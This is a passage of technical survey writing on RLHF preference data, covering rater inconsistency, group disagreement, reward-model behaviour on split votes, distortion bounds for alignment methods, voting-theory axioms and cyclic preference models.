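Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion. They reanalysed two datasets that contain ratings instead of pairwise votes. One is PRISM, the slider ratings mentioned earlier. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100.

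In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which someone had rated nearly the same prompt and answer twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases, or 20%. (The paper also gives a rate of about 55%, but this seems to include different answers to similar prompts, which people should score differently.) In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt and answer were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

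The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and that people had formed a preference on the spot in another 14. Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to a prompt, so they could reasonably score the same greeting lower when the other answers were better.

Rewording a request changed some people's ratings in the PluriHarms data. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

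Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing the less consistent raters changes harm labels. For each type of harm, they divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. The abstract presents this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but if the two halves contributed equally, removing one would move the overall average by only about half as much.

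They also simulated labels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Using only consistent raters changed the label for 17 requests, or about 11% if the simulation covered all 150. Using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11 requests. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two groups, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

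Even the smaller figure may be a poor measure of mistakes. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were, so a careful rater should give a wide range of scores within one type of harm. Someone who rates every request about privacy at 90 looks both consistent and strict, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The dataset also concentrates on borderline requests, whose labels change easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

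They advise repeating some items. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But repeats don't reveal when raters understand the question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer repeated items consistently, so their disagreement would look like a lasting difference in values when clearer instructions might remove it.

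### Why predictions of votes stop at 66%

If differences between answers decided every vote, a good enough model could predict people's choices from the text. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, tried this with votes from its HUMAINE project, in which people talk to two anonymous language models and choose between them. *The State of HUMAINE*, its 2026 report, states that Prolific used about 50,000 votes with a clear winner and could predict which model a person would choose only about 66% of the time.

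Several attempts to improve the predictions barely helped. Having a language model read both conversations, and in some tests the voter's past reasoning too, changed accuracy by about one point. Dividing voters into types with different preferences didn't help either. Adding new features that a language model had found, and that seemed to explain people's choices, made predictions 1.4 points worse. Prolific doesn't conclude that the other 34% is noise, because it hasn't yet asked people to repeat their comparisons.

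The answer could depend a lot on the kind of noise. Suppose Prolific's participants would repeat 68% of their choices, as in the memory study. If they make a mistake on 20% of all choices, a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time, and Prolific's predictors would have much room to improve. If they instead flip a coin on 64% of choices and are certain about the rest, they would still repeat 68% of their choices overall, but a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time, so Prolific's predictors would already be close to the limit.

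Prolific also points out that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' ratings, and suspects that this figure and the 66% rate of correct predictions are related. Their closeness is weak evidence of that, because a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities.

Repeated votes also can't reveal a mistake that most voters share, because voters who all like flattery will agree with each other and with their own earlier votes. Prolific found that, for a given pair of models, an answer's odds of winning rose by 28% when it was one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal. They rose by 12% when it was one standard deviation more flattering, even after accounting for the quality of the answer. A language model measured both goal achievement and flattery, so these figures are approximate.

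### Which differences belong to groups

Many datasets can't show whether lasting disagreements follow age, country or politics. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for example, has votes from 115 people but doesn't record who cast which vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets don't reliably identify raters, and suggests that changes in a rater's own state may also cause disagreement.

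*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a newer dataset that Meta released. It links each of its 233,319 comparisons to one of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median person made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the same set of answers for 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore study both how consistent one person's preferences are and how people differ over the same answers.

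The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in these countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers selected to reflect different values, such as a religious outlook, a secular one and a balance of the two. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but a substantial number leaned clearly in each direction. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two value dimensions in the analysis.

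The 21 language models tested varied much less than people did. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and individualist values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking it to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Low disagreement in a dataset may therefore mean only that raters weren't shown the answers they would have disagreed about.

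Group differences also appear in votes on whole language models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, analysed an earlier stage of HUMAINE, with 23,404 people in the US and UK and 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

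Yet a person's group only weakly predicts how they will vote. In the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact, while the content of the requests explained 27%. Prolific also says that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but it based that figure on how much people wrote in optional comments, not on which model they chose.

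Small differences between individuals can still reorder a leaderboard. If one group prefers model A to model B by 51% to 49% and another prefers B by the same margin, the models swap places between the two groups' leaderboards, even though knowing a voter's group barely helps predict their vote. Group ranks are therefore a poor measure of how strongly groups disagree, especially in the middle of a leaderboard, where many models are almost tied.

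Recording who voted also shows how much weight each group has. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a subset of the HUMAINE data in which the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392. In an ordinary fit, the largest group would have about ten times the weight of the smallest. Petrova and colleagues instead weighted groups to match the census.

### Reward models and split votes

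A reward model should give two answers similar scores when voters are evenly split. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B on either the majority verdict for each pair or every individual vote. The table shows the average win probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, all votes |
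|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on majority verdicts makes this failure likely, because a 3–1 vote becomes the same label as a 4–0 vote. Training on all the votes preserves the difference, but it lowered the models' confidence almost as much on pairs where raters agreed as on pairs where they split. The models apparently hadn't learned to predict which new pairs would divide people. Each dataset had only about 10,000 pairs, so the cause could be limited data rather than the Bradley-Terry loss.

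Language models that judge answers had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt named a winner about as often when raters split (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When raters split over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This judge would therefore give worse scores to a chatbot designed to refuse whenever some people think it should.

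### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning tries to keep information about disagreement by giving each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved that the ordinary fit follows Borda count, developed two versions. In the first, the network outputs an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. If voters prefer answer a to answer b, the loss is

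−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Suppose A's average is 2 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A will win 99.8% of votes. If A's is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 83%. An answer whose votes stay closer to even than its average score suggests, against many different rivals, will therefore get a wide spread.

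In the second version, the network assigns each answer a probability for every score in a fixed, evenly spaced set. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the probability that a score drawn for the first is higher than a score drawn for the second, plus half the probability of a tie. Neither version separates random mistakes from real differences between raters, because both widen the spread of scores.

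Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF. People had judged half of its answer pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers mixed the two halves without giving the reward model the criterion used for each pair. They then tested the model on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. Each prompt came with one safe and one unsafe answer, and the researchers counted how often the model scored the unsafe one higher. They also measured how well it predicted people's votes on helpfulness for harmless prompts.

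| Reward model | Training votes | Preferred the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of scores, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

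To measure how much hidden information affected the votes, the researchers calculated

r² = (variance of average scores between answers) / (that variance + average variance within an answer's spread).

A lower r² means that hidden information matters more. In the version with an average and a spread, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness votes and 0.77 for harmlessness votes but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden criterion. The other version ranked the three sets of votes the same way, but its values were lower, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions differ so much, a single r² can't be read as the true share of disagreement.

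Both new versions of the reward model, which learn a spread of scores for each answer, preferred unsafe answers more often than the standard model until the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its spread. If one answer has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, their 1st percentiles are about 0.5 and −0.8, so the first answer scores higher. An unsafe answer to a jailbreak prompt tends to have a wide spread because it is helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other.

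The model with the best result, 13.4%, was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. The experiment also tested only how the reward model chose between prepared answers, not how a chatbot trained on its scores would behave. A developer who knows the criterion for each vote could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores. The new method is meant for cases where nobody recorded the criterion.

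This early result dates from 2023, and a later test of the method on real disagreement was less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* applied the version with an average and a spread to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It predicted only 53% and 57% of votes correctly, while Bradley-Terry models trained on majority verdicts got 66% and 68%. It was slightly better than Bradley-Terry at detecting splits. Given one pair of answers on which raters split and one on which they agreed, it would pick out the split pair about 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 46% and 48% for Bradley-Terry.

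Their own version matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and detected splits 62% and 58% of the time. It allowed for raters reacting similarly to the two answers, and it learned from whether they had declared a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5 detected splits 65% of the time. Both methods used information that a simple vote for one answer doesn't contain.

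## What training on the score does to its errors

Developers train chatbots on the scores from reward models, so an error in the scores can change what a chatbot writes. The size of the change depends on how the training method uses the scores.

### From score gaps to probabilities

With a KL penalty of strength τ, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

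For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". For any two answers, this gives a formula that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states in terms of log-odds:

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/τ.

Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by τ, to the policy's initial log-odds. When τ is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

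In the earlier cycle, each of three answers beat the next with 70% of the vote, but voters saw A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. The fit put A 0.71 above B, with C halfway between. If the starting policy writes all three answers equally often, the best policy is:

| τ | A | C | B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 2 to 1 |
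| 0.5 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | About 1,260 to 1 |

Voters gain nothing from this change. Each answer wins half its votes against a random answer from the starting policy, so every policy in the table also wins half. The last policy almost always writes A, although 70% of voters prefer C to A.

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so it uses only the order of the scores. With four answers drawn from the same starting policy, it picks A 80% of the time, C 19% and B 1%. These figures would be the same if A's lead were 0.001 instead of 0.71. In training with a KL penalty of 0.1, a lead of 0.001 would barely change the policy. Best-of-n selection is therefore safer when the scores have the right order but the wrong gaps, while training with a KL penalty is safer when the order is wrong but the gaps are tiny.

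Even with a KL penalty, an answer with a higher reward can remain less likely than one with a lower reward. If the starting policy produces B 20 times as often as A, and A's reward is 1 higher, training with τ = 1 still leaves B about seven times as likely. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), two reward functions that rank answers alike also produce policies that rank them alike if the starting policy already has the same order.

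Disagreement between voters also distorts the gaps, but in a different way. In an earlier example, two groups of equal size had reward gaps of 3 and −1, which average 1, but their pooled votes gave a gap of 0.45. Suppose everyone agrees on a gap of 0.45 between another pair of answers. Training then pushes equally hard on both pairs, although the average gap is more than twice as large for the first. No choice of τ can correct this, because τ rescales every gap by the same factor.

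### When a majority becomes a near-certainty

A policy can also exaggerate preferences that the reward model has learned perfectly. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, so the correct reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B, training with τ = 1 makes it write A 60% of the time, matching the vote. With τ = 0.5 it writes A 69% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time.

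Writing A nearly every time is an improvement if voters all want the same thing and the 40% chose B by mistake. But if 40% of people reliably want B, they now almost never get it. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 60–40 split to argue for "preference matching", in which a policy writes answers in proportion to their support. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the right scores for this when the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a policy trained with a KL penalty writes answers in those proportions only if τ is 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to write each answer.

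As τ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting policy can produce. Liu and colleagues note that such a policy tends to collapse to a single answer whether or not that answer is a Condorcet winner. Real training stops well before this limit and only approximates the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists sampling, noisy gradients and limits on the size of each update among the practical complications.

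### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a policy trained on votes can fall short of the best policy for voters on average. In their model, each voter gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))).

Voters can have different utilities but share the same β, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. At β = 4.6, a voter who compares an answer worth 1 with an answer worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The bounds assume unlimited votes, so they measure the utility lost through voting itself, not through too little data.

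Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are many answers to a prompt. To 19% of voters, one special answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. To the other 81%, the special answer is worth nothing and the rest are worth 0.1 each. The special answer's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other. But the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance in the votes, so every pair splits 50–50. No method can identify the special answer from these votes, and with enough answers to choose from, it will almost certainly pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.3.

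This proof covers any method that uses one vote per person. When each person casts several linked votes, it covers the Bradley-Terry fit and any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer.

| Method | Distortion as β grows | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person | At least (½ + o(1))β | At least 2.3 |
| Equilibrium method | (½ + o(1))β | 2.3 |
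| Reward model, no limit on drift | At least (1 − o(1))β and at most O(β²) | Between 2.3 and 5.5 |
| Reward model, limited drift | At least exponential in β | At least 6 |
| Reward model, correlated pairs | Unbounded | Unbounded |

Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows, and drift is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues set a fixed limit on drift instead of penalizing it, but prove that the two approaches are equivalent. In their setting, DPO has the same distortion as a reward model.

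The equilibrium method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for a policy that wins at least half its votes against every permitted rival. Its guarantee depends on how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. The curve's slope at zero is about 2.3 times its average slope between 0 and 4.6, so a policy that wins at least half its votes against another has at least about 1/2.3 of the other's average utility. Since the equilibrium policy wins at least half its votes against the best permitted policy, it has at least that fraction of the best policy's average utility.

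Without a limit on drift, a policy trained on a reward model learns to always write the Borda winner, the answer with the best average record against the answers that voters saw. This answer might not win a direct vote against the answer with the highest utility. The proof therefore has to relate the two through the other answers, which applies the factor of 2.3 twice and gives 5.5.

### An exponential loss

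The example behind the exponential bound uses three kinds of answer. Here is a version with β = 4.6:

| Answer | Utility to 95% of voters | Utility to 5% of voters | Average utility | Votes won against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | |

The majority prefers A to B, but likes C so much more than either that this preference hardly shows in votes involving C. Majority voters choose A over C 2.7% of the time and B over C 1.0% of the time. The minority's preference for B shows much more clearly, because minority voters choose B over C 99% of the time and A over C only half the time. If nearly every vote includes C, the fit therefore puts B 0.16 above A, although 70% of voters would choose A over B in a direct vote.

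This mistake would be harmless if training could move the policy to C, which has by far the highest score. But suppose the starting policy writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C. A limit on drift from the starting policy can then keep C rare but still let the policy shift entirely from A to B. The policy makes that shift, even though B has only about a quarter of A's average utility.

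A smaller minority makes the loss larger, as long as B still scores above A. If A is worth 1/β to the majority, the loss can reach a factor of about 6 at β = 4.6 and about 640 at β = 10. At β = 10, though, a voter would choose a worthless answer over an ideal one only once in 22,000 votes.

The starting policy also has to be extreme. In the 95–5 example, training with τ = 0.05 makes B about 26 times as likely as A, but it also multiplies the odds of C over B by about 10²⁴. Unless C was almost impossible at the start, the policy would write C, which voters strongly prefer.

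Gölz and colleagues point out that their example relies on voters comparing answers very different from those the starting policy writes, and left open what happens when the two match. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered much of this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. If both answers in each pair are independent samples from the starting policy, and the developer caps extreme rewards before training, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches the equilibrium method up to a constant factor. Developers are close to this case if they collect votes on their own model's answers, but may not be if they reuse votes on other models' answers.

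### Why correlated pairs are worse

Pairs are correlated when choosing one answer for a comparison affects which answer voters see beside it, as when a developer always pairs the best sample with the worst. The loss then has no limit, and a chain of comparisons shows why.

Suppose there are 26 answers in a row, β is 4.6, and nearly every vote compares two neighbours. Voters fall into five equal groups. At each step from one answer to the next, one group loses 0.5 in utility and the other four gain 0.1, and the groups take turns losing. The later answer gets 50.9% of the vote at every step, because more voters gain than lose. After 25 steps, each voter has lost 0.5 five times and gained 0.1 twenty times, so everyone is 0.5 worse off, and the first answer would get 91% of a direct vote against the last. But the small leads add up along the chain, so the fit scores the last answer 0.86 above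 the first.

Average utility in this example can fall from 0.74 to 0.24. Smaller steps and a longer chain can bring the last answer's average arbitrarily close to zero, while the first answer's average stays close to 1. A modest number of direct votes between distant answers would expose the problem.

### Reading the worst cases

These bounds describe the worst case, and a typical population of voters could lose far less. They are most useful for showing which conditions cause problems, such as a mismatch between the answers voters compare and the answers the policy can write.

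The ratio also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.4 and the trained one 0.1, the ratio is 4. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for every answer would change the averages to 0.9 and 0.6 and the ratio to 1.5, without changing any votes. A distortion of 4 is therefore alarming only if an answer with zero utility really is worthless. Averaging also treats one person's 0.5 as equal to another's, which can't be verified from votes.

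### Guarantees for groups

A policy can be good on average and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the equilibrium method's guarantee to every group on a list the developer chooses in advance. Its method, GLHF, lets the policy depend on the groups a user belongs to. It compares each group's average utility with what the best single policy for that group would achieve.

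If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could train a separate policy for each. But someone may be young, an expert and a parent, and ten overlapping groups can create up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any voters. GLHF instead keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. Each vote updates the policies of all the voter's groups.

With enough votes, every group's distortion is at most the equilibrium method's bound, about 2.3 at β = 4.6. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit on drift allows the policy to write it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users takes about ten times as many total votes as for a group with 10%. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case bound.

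Brodkey and colleagues tested the method in two small studies. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The other used ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, given by Claude Haiku 4.5 playing 16 personas. The researchers turned the ratings into simulated votes, one per person, and used ratings from other people to measure the results. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

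| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with several groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Standard equilibrium method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The coffee study directly measures how training can affect people with less common preferences. Both policies that treated everyone alike raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group did better with no training. In the study of explanations, all the trained policies did better than no training, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong and the personas rarely liked them best.

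The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, which may have exaggerated the benefit of grouping. Neither study trained a language model or included a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model. The harm to some coffee drinkers came from giving everyone the same policy, so a single reward model could cause it too, but the study doesn't show how large that effect would be. The earlier finding that 21 language models gave less varied answers than people wanted is consistent with such an effect but doesn't isolate the effect of training on scores.

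### The case from voting theory

Distortion measures how far a method's result can fall short of the best possible one. Voting theorists more often ask whether a method obeys basic rules, called axioms, and the Bradley-Terry fit breaks several of them.

The fit violates three axioms in an earlier example, where 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. It puts B first. The three axioms would put A first because, respectively, most voters rank it first, it beats each other answer head to head, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair.

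Adding a near-copy of one answer can also change which answer the fit ranks first. Suppose 70% of voters rank the answers A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. A has an average win probability of 70%, against 65% for B, so A comes first. Now add a lightly reworded copy of C. Everyone prefers B to the copy as well, so B's average rises to 77% while A's stays at 70%, and B takes first place. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress that language models produce such copies all the time. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but this requires choosing how to measure similarity.

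Even when every voter prefers one answer to another, the reward model can fail to score it higher, as the earlier example with weighted-sum rewards showed. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen with a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward functions.

Breaking an axiom isn't always a fault. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with only narrow majority support, which some people would consider a virtue. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. The objection about near-copies is harder to answer, because the winner shouldn't depend on how many times a sampler reworded a losing answer.

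### The reply, and whether its assumption holds

Xiao and colleagues suggest that RLHF works so well in practice, despite breaking many axioms, because of how companies collect votes. Their main assumption is that exactly one labeler judges each pair of answers to a prompt. Different labelers may judge different pairs, and the verdicts may form cycles.

Every win probability in the data is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beat. An answer that beat all its rivals has the most wins and comes first. Xiao and colleagues also study a modified method for data with several voters per pair, which replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. Their results, for answers whose scores can vary independently, are:

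| Axiom | Several votes per pair | One verdict per pair | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that everyone prefers ranks higher | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first choice of most voters ranks first | No | No | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner ranks first | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ranking follows every majority when possible | No | Yes | Yes |

The assumption fits rankings like those from InstructGPT's labelers, which order every pair of answers. But in most preference datasets, each answer appears in only one comparison, so most pairs are never compared.

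Even when the assumption holds, the theorem's guarantee applies to the winner among the recorded verdicts, which may not be the winner among voters. In the 60–40 example, if a different random labeler judges each pair, A beats both rivals in only 36% of datasets, B beats both in 40%, and the verdicts form a cycle in the remaining 24%. If one random labeler judges all three pairs, A wins 60% of the time.

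A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of similar prompts each have one verdict, and the network can't predict which labeler judged which prompt, it learns the pooled vote shares. About 60% of the verdicts will favour answers like A over answers like B, but the fit will return to Borda order, with B on top. Collecting one verdict per pair therefore spreads the disagreement across prompts rather than removing it from the data.

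The size of the scores is also a problem. When an answer wins every recorded vote, its lead depends on the ridge penalty or whatever else keeps its score finite, and that lead affects how far training with a KL penalty shifts the policy toward the answer. Majority verdicts have the same weakness. They put A first in the 60–40 example, but they treat a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote alike, so a policy trained on them could favor the winner equally strongly in both cases.

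Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard RLHF "largely incidental" because it comes from the cost of hiring a second labeler. They recommend using the majority verdict if companies begin to collect several votes per pair.

A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that voters often agree. When nearly everyone prefers a correct, clear answer to a confused one, Borda count, majority rule and average utility all rank the same answer first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that training on a reward improves results when the goal is well defined and stable, because training makes good answers more frequent. By the same argument, training on one fixed weighting of several goals narrows the range of answers, which is a problem when users' goals differ. RLHF's overall success is therefore weak evidence that it handles divided opinions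 well, because a large gain on prompts where people agree can hide a loss on the few where they don't.

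## Preference models that drop the single score or the single voter

Standard reward models assume that each answer has a single score and that all voters are of one kind. Researchers have tried dropping each assumption. Giving each answer several numbers lets a model represent cycles in preferences, and separating voters lets it represent people who want different things.

### Several numbers per answer

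A network can represent a cycle if it reads two answers together and predicts which will win. But comparing nine answers this way takes 36 evaluations, or 72 if the network reads each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a general preference model that needs only nine. Like a reward model, it reads each answer separately, but it outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and

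log-odds(i beats j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping i and j only changes the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities always add up to 100%. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

To get a cycle, place three answers at equal distances around a circle:

| Answer | Angle | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
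| B | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which gives A 70% of the vote. The same calculation gives B 70% against C, and C 70% against A. On the circle, each answer beats any other less than half a turn ahead of it, so wins can form a cycle.

Longer embeddings contain several such pairs of numbers. The model adds up their products, weighting each pair according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough embedding can reproduce any table of win probabilities between 0% and 100%. Training uses ordinary pairwise votes.

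Zhang and colleagues also built the cyclic test set described earlier. Their model predicted every label correctly, while Bradley-Terry models reached 63% at best. The four versions of the test had only 216 to 363 examples each, and the models were trained for 50 passes on data from the same sets. The perfect score therefore shows that the model can learn cycles when they are present, but it doesn't show that ordinary votes contain any.

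On ordinary data, the gain was larger for the smaller network. Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a network with 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. Each RewardBench item has one better and one worse answer, so a single score per answer could get every item right, and the gain can't have come from representing cycles in the test.

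### A score plus a cyclic part

Two numbers per answer can represent a cycle among A, B and C, but not if a fourth answer, D, is better than all three. A, B and C would all have to lie less than half a turn ahead of D, which is impossible because they surround the centre of the circle.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding an ordinary reward to the formula:

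log-odds(i beats j) = (r_i − r_j) + (a_i b_j − b_i a_j).

If D has a reward of 2, the others have 0, and D shares A's place on the circle, then D beats A with a probability of 88%, B with 95% and C with 76%. The other three still form a cycle. This hybrid model still needs only one evaluation per answer.

Four numbers per answer would also make it possible to represent D, using one pair for the cycle and the other for overall quality. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed embedding length, some cycle cannot be represented together with a dominant answer, but their proof rules out only one way of embedding the cycle.

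They tested the idea on artificial data with four answers, three that formed a cycle and a fourth that was better than all of them. All the models first learned to recognise the dominant answer, which gave an accuracy of about 75%, because three of the six pairs include that answer and guessing gets half of the other three right. The hybrid reached this stage sooner and then learned the cycle, while the general preference model with two numbers per answer never did.

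The formula resembles the Hodge decomposition, but training doesn't guarantee that it fully separates the overall ranking from the cycles. The cyclic part is free of any overall ranking only if the embeddings average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part included some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic the votes are.

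Huang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry and general preference models again, which is a check on the earlier result. In RewardBench 2, a harder test, the model must pick the best of four answers. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best-performing embedding size.

| Test | Parameters | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | |
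| RewardBench | 8 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | |
| RewardBench | 2 billion | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 2 billion | Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

In the rerun, the small Bradley-Terry model scored about five points higher than in the original study, and most of the general preference model's seven-point lead disappeared. One possible reason is a setting that multiplies the model's output by ten inside the loss. Huang and colleagues used it for every type of model, while Zhang and colleagues list it only for their own.

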